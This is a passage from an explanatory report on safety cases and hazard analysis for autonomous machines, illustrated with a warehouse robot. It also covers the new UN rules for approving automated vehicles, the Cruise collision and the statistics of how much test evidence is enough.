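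The results also depend on the analyst. Berger describes the handbook's instructions for the fourth step as rather vague and replaces them with lists of questions. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) presents a formal procedure for the same step. He reports that it is more rigorous and repeatable and often catches previously unknown flaws, but that its extra rules take longer to teach.

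### Claim, argument and evidence

A hazard analysis produces a list of requirements, and a safety case explains why meeting them makes the machine acceptably safe. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the three basic elements of a safety case. A claim is a statement about safety that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record. The argument connects the evidence to the claims, usually by breaking a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly.

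Adler and Klaes contrast this with compliance with a standard. An auditor can check that a maker has produced every document the standard requires, but only the people who wrote the standard know why those documents should add up to safety. That is acceptable when the machine resembles the ones they had in mind, but it works badly for learned components. At SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, a safety function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times when needed. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual precautions. Following a table of recommended techniques will not close that gap, so the maker has to argue for safety from the whole design.

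A good safety case also states the assumptions its argument depends on. For example, if an infrared camera detects workers by their body heat, somebody has to check that the workers' clothing lets enough heat through. No other component can guarantee this, so the assumption becomes a restriction on what workers wear. Many engineers draw the structure of the case in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows in which claims, assumptions and evidence have different shapes.

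Counter-evidence is anything that makes a claim less likely to be true. A maker that looks for it and records what it finds gives a reviewer much more information than one that only collects successes.

### A short safety case for the warehouse robot

A real case would run to many pages. Its core might look like this:

| Claim | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In this building, the robot is acceptably safe for trained workers on foot | Claims 2 to 6 together | An injury or near miss that none of the claims covers |
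| 2. The maker has found the ways the robot could injure a worker | STPA records, interviews with workers, near-miss logs from similar sites | A new hazard that a reviewer finds by walking through the building |
| 3. In an open aisle, the scanner stops the robot before contact | Braking tests, the scanner's certificate | Longer stops on a dusty floor |
| 4. Where a worker could step out at close range, the robot is already moving at 0.5 m/s or less | Claim 5 where the camera has a clear view, a fixed speed limit elsewhere | Logs of faster passes with a worker nearby |
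| 5. The detector reports a visible worker early enough for the robot to slow down | 2,000 staged approaches | Misses that cluster by clothing, posture or light |
| 6. The warehouse keeps to the conditions that the other claims assume | Site rules, lighting checks | Taller racks, another maker's robots |

Suppose the maker had decided that the detector needs to succeed in 99.5 per cent of approaches, based on how rarely workers step out just as a robot passes. It succeeds in 1,994 of the 2,000, or 99.7 per cent, which supports claim 5 if 2,000 approaches are a large enough sample. But three of the six misses came from the 40 approaches in which the worker wore a hooded coat in dim light. That is a miss rate of 7.5 per cent, which contradicts the claim for workers in hooded coats on winter mornings.

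The maker could retrain the detector, improve the lighting or apply the fixed speed limit in dim aisles. The speed limit is the quickest option, and it also changes the safety case, because claim 5 would then cover only well-lit aisles. It would be wrong to add a paragraph explaining that hooded coats are unusual, because their rarity in the test data is weak evidence of how many workers wear them in January.

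### Three tests of "acceptably safe"

A safety case has to define the word "acceptably" in Claim 1. In Britain, employers must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Since a 1949 court case about a coal mine, this has meant that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose that slowing the robots at every gap would cut the yearly chance of a death in the warehouse from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and that the firm values preventing a death at £2 million. The precaution is then worth £200 a year. If it cost £300 a year, the firm could refuse it under an ordinary cost-benefit test but probably not under ALARP. At £20,000 a year, it could refuse under ALARP too. The courts have not fixed an exact ratio of cost to benefit above which a firm may refuse. Cost also cannot justify exceeding an upper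 limit on risk, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated as a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death for workers in most industries.

The requirement to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) creates continuing pressure to improve safety, because a precaution may become compulsory when its cost falls. Applying it to learned components is difficult, since weighing risk against cost requires a probability of harm, and nobody can state one with confidence for a detector that may miss a person because of their coat or the lighting.

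Another test requires the new system to be at least as safe as whatever it replaces, a principle with a long history on French railways. If forklifts with drivers injured four workers a year and robots doing the same work would injure two, the robots pass. Data for the comparison often exist, but the test is easy to pass when what is being replaced has a poor safety record. The test can also hide a transfer of risk. If drivers noticed workers in wheelchairs and the robots do not, total injuries can fall while those workers become less safe.

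Comparing a machine with a competent human sets a higher standard than comparing it with the average one, since the average includes people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, suggest using a "careful and competent" driver to decide how many stop signs an automated car may miss per 1,000 miles. The comparison is difficult because machines and humans make different mistakes. A robot that is better overall than a competent forklift driver might still run into a worker in plain view, which the driver would almost never do.

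These tests work best together. A comparison gives a minimum that the public can understand, provided the maker reports it separately for the groups most at risk. Under ALARP, the maker must then consider what else it could reasonably do, even if the robot already outperforms the forklift drivers.

### AMLAS and the learned component

Claim 5 is the hardest to support. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the first version of a University of York method for supporting claims like it. AMLAS mainly covers components that learn from labelled examples before use, such as a frozen person detector. Its six stages run alongside development, and the team can return to an earlier stage if a result is bad. Each stage includes a template for the matching part of the argument.

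In the first stage, the maker works out what the surrounding system needs from the component. The warehouse robot takes about a metre to slow from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second, and it should finish slowing half a metre before the gap. If the planner also waits for half a second of images before it reacts, the robot travels another 0.75 metres. The total is about 2.2 metres, so the maker might require the detector to report any visible worker from 3 metres away. This requirement would be the same whatever technology the detector used.

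The second stage translates it into something a developer can measure. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a stop sign detector, which must find a sign in 95 per cent of video frames within 80 metres, report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They combine these requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. They say the developer must then show that this score guarantees all three requirements. The developer must also set the conditions in which the score has to hold, such as rain, fog, glare and damaged signs.

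Loose wording in such a requirement can let an unsafe system meet it. If a tester averages the 95 per cent over all signs, a detector could miss one sign in twenty in every frame where it appears and still pass. A car would then drive straight through the junction at that sign. For the warehouse robot, the requirement should therefore apply to each approach to a worker, with separate results for different clothing and lighting.

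In the third stage, the team specifies the data, which must resemble the place of use, cover the relevant conditions, be accurately labelled and include enough examples of each class. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team must remove the signs that British roads do not have. There are too few pictures of heavy rain, so the team adds artificial ones. It also withholds a separate set of verification data from the developers.

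The fourth stage covers training. The developers log why they chose a type of model and why they picked one candidate over the others. If several candidates meet the requirements, the developers have to weigh misses against false alarms. A false alarm delays the warehouse robot by a few seconds, while a miss may break somebody's leg. But if false alarms slow the robot too often, staff will be tempted to override it.

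In the fifth stage, the team tests the chosen model on the verification data, which should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Developers can sometimes also prove mathematically that small changes to a picture will not change the model's output, but the techniques cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses. In the sixth stage, the team puts the model into the machine and checks that it still meets the requirements with the real camera and the rest of the software.

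AMLAS requires developers to document choices that would otherwise stay in private notes, but it does not set numerical thresholds. A team could complete all six stages using a threshold that is too low and produce a well-structured safety argument for a detector that is unsafe.

### SACE and UL 4600 for the whole machine

A good detector can still be part of a dangerous robot. York's companion method, Safety Assurance of autonomous systems in Complex Environments (SACE), deals with the whole system, its surroundings and how the two interact. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE sits above AMLAS and has eight stages. The 2022 edition arranges them as follows, here with the warehouse robot:

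1. Describe the operating context, including the building, the people and the decisions the robot will make for itself.
2. Find hazardous scenarios, such as a worker who steps out from between racks.
3. Define a safe operating concept, for example that the robot always passes gaps slowly.
4. Turn the concept into safety requirements for the system and its parts. The detector's share goes to AMLAS.
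5. Show that the design meets them, for example that the scanner can cut the drive without the planner.
6. Look for hazardous failures that the design itself introduces, and manage them.
7. Decide what happens outside the operating context, as when a power cut dims the lights or a child walks in.
8. Verify that the finished system meets its requirements.

The seventh stage is especially important for autonomous machines because they have no driver to notice that conditions have changed. For example, the mine-inspection drone that Farrell and colleagues describe has no satellite positioning underground and may lose its radio signal, so its safety case centres on its ability to retrace its path and land by itself.

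Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues issued version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* in July 2026. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as a method for complex but known domains, and adapts its principles to railway systems still at the concept stage. A maker that cannot yet describe where its robot will work therefore has a problem at the first stage of SACE.

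UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, is a checklist for the same task. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a guide to developing safety cases for fully automated vehicles. The standard lists the topics that a case must address, including hazards, interaction with people, machine learning, software tools, maintenance, testing and data from the field. Each topic has prompts, many drawn from things that were forgotten in earlier projects. The maker must always respond to some prompts but may set others aside if it gives a reason.

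The standard does not set a pass mark for driving or prescribe any technology. A manufacturer can therefore address every prompt and still have a weak safety case, but it cannot easily claim that nobody had thought of a listed hazard. UN Regulation 185 has since made safety cases part of the approval of automated driving systems.

### An example from the nuclear industry

Robots in nuclear plants work where people should not go, so their designers can make choices that a carmaker cannot. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) gives advice for this setting. Three of its six authors worked at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, but it is a white paper and has no legal force.

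Its main design principle is that a "governor", a simpler program that engineers can analyse fully, should check a learned component's output before it reaches the motors. If the output calls for a movement outside a safe range, the governor blocks it. The maker can then base most of the safety case on the governor and needs to prove much less about the neural network. The warehouse robot's scanner does a similar job, but it can only stop the robot and cannot check whether a proposed speed is sensible.

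Luckcuck and colleagues recommend introducing autonomy in stages. Operators begin with remote control and hand over one task at a time. The robot stays behind existing physical barriers at first, and remote control remains as a backup, so the safety case must also cover the radio or cable link. The robot should do each task "demonstrably as safely" as a trained operator. Designers should use opaque machine learning only where they need it, and should avoid systems that keep learning in use unless absolutely necessary.

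Under one principle, people may come near the robot only after somebody has demonstrated that it cannot harm them under any circumstance, including failures. That makes sense in a radioactive cell, where the robot is used so that people don't have to go in, but it would not transfer to a warehouse. A 300 kg machine in a shared aisle could never meet that requirement, so its maker needs a test like ALARP.

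The white paper also mentions a study in which researchers used a crude simulator to reproduce 32 of 33 software bugs from a robot's field trial. This is encouraging for makers who cannot test inside a reactor building. However, the researchers already knew which bugs to look for, and finding unknown bugs is harder.

### How a reviewer attacks a case

A reviewer who reads a safety case from the top down tends to find it convincing, because its author arranged it to be. It is better to start with what the case leaves out. Berger's worked example of STPA shows how people can overlook an obvious hazard. In the example, an imaginary 30-tonne autonomous machine carries goods around an industrial site at up to 30 km/h. It needs about 15 metres to stop from top speed, but its safety sensors can only detect a person who is no more than 4 metres away.

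The guide assumes that the machine can stop within the distance it observes, and it leaves the machine's own safety functions out of the analysis to keep the example short. If the machine cannot stop in that distance, other sensors, electronic tags and traffic lights might compensate, but Berger notes that some people may not carry tags. The simplification is harmless in a teaching example, but a reviewer of a real case should compare the stopping distance with the observed distance before reading anything else. She should also visit the site and ask the workers what annoys them about the machine's behaviour.

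Test data that differ from the operating domain are another weak point. In the stop-sign example, the car will use a different camera from the one that took the pictures. Paterson and colleagues suggest arguing that the two cameras perform comparably and produce images at the same resolution. A reviewer could accept that as a start, then ask about the lens, the colours and the camera's height above the road. She might find a similar mismatch for the warehouse robot if the maker photographed its own staff, in high-visibility vests, in a bright showroom.

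Evidence can be sound but irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support. One way to check is to ask whether the evidence would be different if the claim were false. The certificate for the detector's camera and computer covers hardware faults, so it would be the same even if the detector routinely missed people in hooded coats. It therefore cannot support claim 5. Mathematical proofs need the same check. In the stop-sign example, the proof about fog covers only the pictures in the verification set, and only fog that behaves like the model of fog, so it cannot rule out a mistake on a new picture.

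### The case against safety cases

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, and that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. But BAE Systems had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and more than 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the safety case became a way of documenting that belief.

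Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was badly made, and Haddon-Cave did not recommend abolishing safety cases. He wanted them to be shorter and written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and he suggested calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. The defenders' reply is fair but incomplete, because officials and an outside adviser had let the Nimrod case through, so the format allowed a poor analysis to pass for a finished one.

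In a related objection, Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and explain away any evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, and it affects honest engineers as much as cynical ones. Leveson wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in STPA.

A safety case can answer much of this criticism if it must include counter-evidence for every claim and the reviewer's job is to try to disprove the argument. The hooded coats would then appear in the case as a failed claim. But the maker still chooses most of the tests and usually pays for the review. To address this, the regulator should be able to order its own tests.

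*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further criticisms from researchers and practitioners, including a lack of guidance on how to build a good argument. AMLAS, SACE and UL 4600 partly address this lack, although Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. Safety cases are also poor at expressing confidence. If an argument has ten independent steps and each has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60 per cent. This calculation is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and an error in one may do no harm. Still, a reader who finds every step plausible can easily become too confident in the whole argument, and engineers have no agreed method for correcting this.

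The remaining objection is that hardly anyone has shown that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. But a new regulator and many engineering changes arrived at about the same time, so researchers cannot easily isolate the effect of safety cases. Major accidents are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison.

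Supporters can answer that the evidence for rival approaches is little better, as the National Academies found for regulatory designs in general. That is a reason not to replace safety cases with something equally untested, but it gives no positive reason to trust them. For now, the main argument for safety cases is that there is no alternative for components that nobody can fully specify, which is a good reason to use them for the person detector. Regulators could improve the evidence cheaply by recording which defects reviewers find in each safety case, what the maker changed as a result, and whether later accidents involved hazards that the safety case had missed.

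## Approving and supervising automated vehicles by safety case

Automated vehicles will soon give regulators much more experience of safety cases. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, voted for two texts that make a safety case the main evidence that an automated driving system is safe. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) sets essentially the same technical requirements for countries that may prefer another method, such as self-certification. Both cover cars, buses and lorries that do all the driving within their operating domain, including those that require a person to take over on request.

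### Two treaties and their start dates

The two texts belong to different treaties, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how their legal effects differ:

| | UN Regulation 185 | GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Members include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binds the countries that apply it | None until a country puts it into its own law |
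| Who judges the safety case | A type approval authority | Depends on national law |
| Approval in one country | Valid in the others that apply the regulation | Gives no rights elsewhere |

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, so no vehicle can have an approval under it. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect on about 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. A country can also accept it but postpone applying it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

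GTR 26 has no comparable date. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the vote itself establishes a global technical regulation, and each member then decides how much of it to adopt. A member that cannot adopt it must explain why in writing.

China's delegate said in January that the national rules would build on the draft of GTR 26 and add more detail, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The resulting mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, GlobalAutoRegs reports. By contrast, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text of GTR 26 into its regulations.

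### The competent and careful driver

Both texts require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and to pose no unreasonable risk. The more specific duties are also qualitative. For example, Sidley quotes a requirement in the draft of GTR 26 that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision". Neither text has an equivalent of Regulation 157's cut-in formula, so the manufacturer has to work out what a competent and careful driver would do.

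According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance on the two texts allows a manufacturer to compare its system with a reference driver, define the behaviour it expects, or combine approaches, without favouring any of these options. The manufacturer has to explain its choice, account for national differences and select any data on human drivers carefully.

That choice can determine whether a collision counts as avoidable. In an invented example, a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A reference driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops after about 24 metres and misses her. If the reference driver takes 1.25 seconds to react, the car needs about 31 metres to stop and hits her at about 33 km/h. A maker that used the slower driver could say that a competent driver would not have avoided this collision. A fixed formula would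 set the same reaction time for every maker, but under Regulation 185 an assessor has to find the extra half second in the safety case and decide whether it is reasonable.

### One application, from filing to approval

Suppose a company that makes twelve-seat driverless shuttles for town roads applies to an EU country's approval authority in spring 2027. The shuttles have a top speed of 40 km/h, and their operating domain includes rain and darkness but excludes snow.

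The authority begins with the company's safety management system, which must cover the shuttle's development, production and operation. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, already follows this order under a separate EU rule for small production runs. Its *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function* lists a safety management system certificate among the preconditions for an application.

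An audit of this kind can easily become a check on documents. In July 2026 the drafters of the guidance considered a proposal to replace a sentence that expected companies to develop competence through structured training. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposed text focuses on "the existence and maintenance" of training plans. An auditor can quickly confirm that a plan exists, but its existence is weak evidence that the engineer who releases new software understands the software's risks. Another passage of the guidance covers the qualifications and experience of people whose decisions affect safety, and a good auditor would spend more time on it.

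The company also files its safety case and a description of the operating domain. One claim in the safety case is that the shuttle will stop for a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked van. The company supports this claim with 10,000 simulated encounters, 300 on a test track and six months of driving on public roads. Regulation 185 calls for evidence from all three settings because none is enough alone.

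The authority cannot repeat all this work. It examines whether the scenarios cover what the company could reasonably foresee, then runs confirmatory tests on a sample of the evidence. For example, it might stage 20 of the simulated encounters on a track with a dummy. If the shuttle stops where the simulation predicted, the authority has some reason to believe the other 9,980 results. If it stops a metre further on, all the simulated results may be wrong, and the authority can ask for more tests or refuse the approval.

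Once the authority approves the shuttle, the company can offer it without a second technical assessment in every other country that applies Regulation 185. This is the main attraction of the 1958 agreement for manufacturers.

### A reportable event

That November, wet leaves cover a sensor on one of the shuttles. The shuttle detects the problem and should reach a "mitigated risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk, such as a halt at the kerb. Instead it drives on for 200 metres. The company has to report this because the shuttle failed to reach a safe state in the way the safety case described.

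The company sends the authority a short-term report and covers the event again in its periodic report. Some of the company's evidence comes from a recorder that every such vehicle must carry. The recorder stores safety data, including when the system was switched on or off, and an amendment to the draft of GTR 26 proposed that images should run from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The draft guidance requires the data to be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, so an investigator should not need the company's software to read them. The company then corrects the fault and revises the safety case.

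Suppose instead that the shuttle stops promptly, but just beyond a blind bend. It has reached a mitigated risk condition, so this reporting duty does not apply. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE, an engineering standards body, pointed out in April 2026 that the text requires no report when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with others on the way to a stop. In July the drafters removed a passage about stopping places from the guidance and deferred cases where a poorly chosen place contributes to a collision. If a van hits the shuttle, the collision may be reportable in its own right. But if every driver brakes in time, the authority may never hear of the near miss, even though it could keep happening at the same bend.

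It is also unclear how a report should affect the approval. In October the European Commission proposed specifying how findings from vehicles on the road should lead to corrective action and a review of the approval.

### Supervision without federal approval in the United States

Driverless cars do not need a federal authority to accept a safety case before they go on US roads. The states have taken varied approaches, with limited guidance from NHTSA (Congressional Research Service, 2026). NHTSA learns most of what it knows about how automated vehicles drive after they are in traffic.

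Much of that information comes from a standing order issued in 2021, which requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Reports of the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian, were due within a day until a 2025 revision allowed five days. According to OMB.report, a site that publishes federal paperwork filings, a company must also report any crash of an automated vehicle after which a vehicle has to be towed. If the company learns something materially new about certain items, it has a month to send an update. The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the crash counts alone cannot show which fleet is safer.

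NHTSA also publishes voluntary guidance, which it began to revise on 31 July 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, possible chapters include safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and roadworks. The agency plans to release the drafts chapter by chapter and will accept comments until at least July 2027. Companies will not be legally required to follow the finished guidance, but lawyers may well cite it after a crash.

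California requires separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for testing automated vehicles with a safety driver, testing them without one and deploying them to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Companies must report collisions within ten days, and the DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to ticket.

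The DMV proposed further changes in April 2025, including reports on hard braking and immobilised vehicles, and a power to restrict a fleet's size, area or speed without suspending the whole permit. That power matters because a regulator that can only shut down a service may hesitate to do so over a moderate problem.

### The Cruise collision

An instructive failure of this kind of supervision began in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to roughly 11 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

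Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is often a sensible response to a minor side impact because it clears the road. Here it was dangerous because the car had located the woman incorrectly. In an STPA hazard analysis, analysts would look for conditions in which the command to pull over could itself cause harm.

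Cruise staff met the DMV and NHTSA the next day. Senior employees already knew about the dragging, but nobody mentioned it aloud to the regulators. The staff relied on a video to show it, but connection problems interrupted playback. The DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. It learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

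The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, three weeks after the collision, citing the safety risk and misrepresentation. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that it had found no plan to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards the regulators. Cruise paid for the investigation, so the finding on intent deserves some caution. In November 2024 the company admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

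NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million and the criminal settlement added $500,000, small sums for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its core service. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

A safety case would not have prevented this failure of disclosure. The failure is even more worrying in a regime built on safety cases, because the maker chooses much of the evidence and initially decides how to classify each event. Regulators can reduce their dependence on the maker by promptly obtaining the original recordings instead of watching them on a company's screen. The 7-second window in the draft of GTR 26 may be too short, because a car can do further harm after its first stop. The US crash order has a similar weakness. The items that companies must keep up to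 date include the car's movement before the crash but not its movement afterwards, which would have to go into the written narrative.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company can commit an offence if it gives the government false safety information about an automated vehicle or withholds information it has to provide. The penalties are heavier when a death or serious injury results.

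The Act adds a national step after type approval. A vehicle also needs authorisation from the government, which decides whether it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles behind that decision must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The UN's wording is "competent and careful", and both versions leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them.

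Under the British scheme, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for how it drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat is generally not guilty of driving offences such as speeding. If the vehicle needs nobody in that seat, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. Regulation 185 deals mainly with the manufacturer, so the British scheme is clearer about who is responsible for a vehicle in daily service.

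The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame, and who can require people to hand over evidence. With such inspectors, the public account of a collision like Cruise's would not have to come from a law firm and an engineering firm that the company chose.

Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expected Britain to rely on the UN text for much of the technical assessment, but noted that secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring was still to come. Britain has designed the strongest answer to the Cruise problem among these regimes, but has not yet shown that it works.

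### Gaps found before the regulation takes effect

Government experts met in Sydney in October 2026 to plan the next phase of work on the UN texts, and several brought lists of faults in them. A British paper compared the requirements in Regulation 185 with the section on how authorities should assess them. It found requirements and assessments with no counterpart, and passages whose wording differed. Where a requirement has no assessment provision, one authority may run a test, another may accept a sentence in the safety case, and a third may overlook the requirement. The paper listed repairing, simplifying or removing the assessment section as options.

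According to another British list, the definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent. This matters because companies use the definition to decide what to report. The European Commission wants occurrences classified by objective, measurable criteria, which would also make it harder for a company to argue that an occurrence belongs in a milder class.

Many vehicle makers will buy an automated driving system from a specialist, and assessing that system once as a separate unit would save work. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency see advantages in this, but warn that the requirements are hard to divide, that companies may withhold information from each other, and that legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, the supplier of the shuttle's software may know how its detector fails in fog, while the shuttle maker decides where to mount the cameras, so neither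 can make the whole safety argument alone. The British paper suggests a shared safety management system and validation in the complete vehicle, which seems the minimum.

The rules also include too little about people who help vehicles remotely. Britain distinguishes between disabling a fleet's driving system, monitoring the fleet, advising a vehicle that is still driving itself, and driving a vehicle remotely. It suggests considering new requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected help does not arrive. This happened on a large scale in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo cars stalled at junctions, and the company said a surge in requests to its remote staff had contributed to the delays. The Commission has proposed that makers prepare a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet.

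Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council warned that the text could be read as requiring some systems to start handing control to any user who asks for it, even one who is unfit to drive. They proposed that a vehicle designed to run without a standby driver should start a handover only if it can establish that someone is available to take over. Japan asked for work on vehicles in which a single AI model does all the driving.

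The group responsible for these corrections holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting the guidance, more than a month after Regulation 185 is due to take effect, so the first applicants and authorities may have to work from a draft.

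### Flexibility and uneven judgement

The arguments for such a flexible text are strong. Fixed tests leave gaps, and fixed limits are slow to change, as Regulation 157 showed. Requiring safety cases lets one regulation cover both a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry, and makers can update their safety cases when they learn something new. This approach also suits countries with different legal systems, which might have disagreed over a detailed test programme.

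But mutual recognition makes a poor judgement more harmful, because a manufacturer can choose where to apply and the other countries then have to accept the result. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to those that grant one. This avoids duplicated work, but a country with a highly skilled authority may have to admit vehicles that a weaker one approved. Lenient local authorities contributed to New Zealand's leaky buildings in a similar way, though that damage stayed in one country.

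A country that finds a fault can use the 1958 agreement's procedure for challenging approved products that do not conform, and national authorities can still enforce their traffic laws. These remedies work best when there is a measurable breach. It is much harder to prove that another authority was wrong to accept a reference driver who takes 1.25 seconds to react.

A UN workshop to encourage uniform practice first met on 15 October 2026. Canada, France and Japan chair it, and associations of testing companies and carmakers provide its secretaries. Participants can exchange interpretations and recommend changes, but discussing general principles may not reveal how differently authorities would decide a real application. A more direct test would give several authorities the same invented safety case, with a few serious flaws hidden in it, and compare what they find. If some approved the slow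 reference driver and others rejected it, the drafters would know where Regulation 185 needs a numerical requirement.

Nobody can say how uneven authorities' judgement will be until they have issued approvals and compared their decisions. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as "definitive validation" of the technology. In the meantime, a few common tests with fixed limits, for situations such as the pedestrian 25 metres ahead, would reduce flexibility only slightly and would stop the most lenient authority from setting the standard for everyone else.

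## Deciding how much test evidence is enough

The invented shuttle company offered its approval authority 10,000 simulated encounters, 300 on a test track and six months of driving on public roads. Regulation 185 leaves the authority to judge whether that is enough. Much of the judgement depends on the quality of the tests, but some of it is arithmetic, which shows that a clean record can prove little by itself.

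### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a machine fails dangerously at an average rate of p per hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). A machine that fails once in a million hours on average will therefore get through a million-hour test without a failure 37 per cent of the time. To reach a confidence level C, the test has to be long enough that a machine at the limit would pass by luck with a probability of no more than 1 − C:

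e^(−pT) ≤ 1 − C, so T ≥ −ln(1 − C) / p

For 95 per cent confidence, the test must run without failure for about three times the average interval between failures at the limit, because −ln(0.05) is about 3.

The best-known use of this formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). At the time, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles that test cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before they put cars on sale.

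The same calculation gives a more achievable target for warehouse robots. Suppose the maker wants to show that the scanner's stopping function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, the upper limit for performance level d. It needs about 3 million hours without a failure, which 500 robots running 6,000 hours each would accumulate in a year. But those robots would already be working among people, and the maker needs the evidence before they start.

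"95 per cent confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test with no failures would happen at most 5 per cent of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95 per cent chance that the machine is safe. Machines that meet the limit can also fail the test. One that is twice as safe as the limit requires will have at least one failure in 78 per cent of such tests, and one that is ten times as safe will fail about a quarter of them.

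### When a failure happens

A tester can plan from the start to tolerate some failures, at the price of a longer test:

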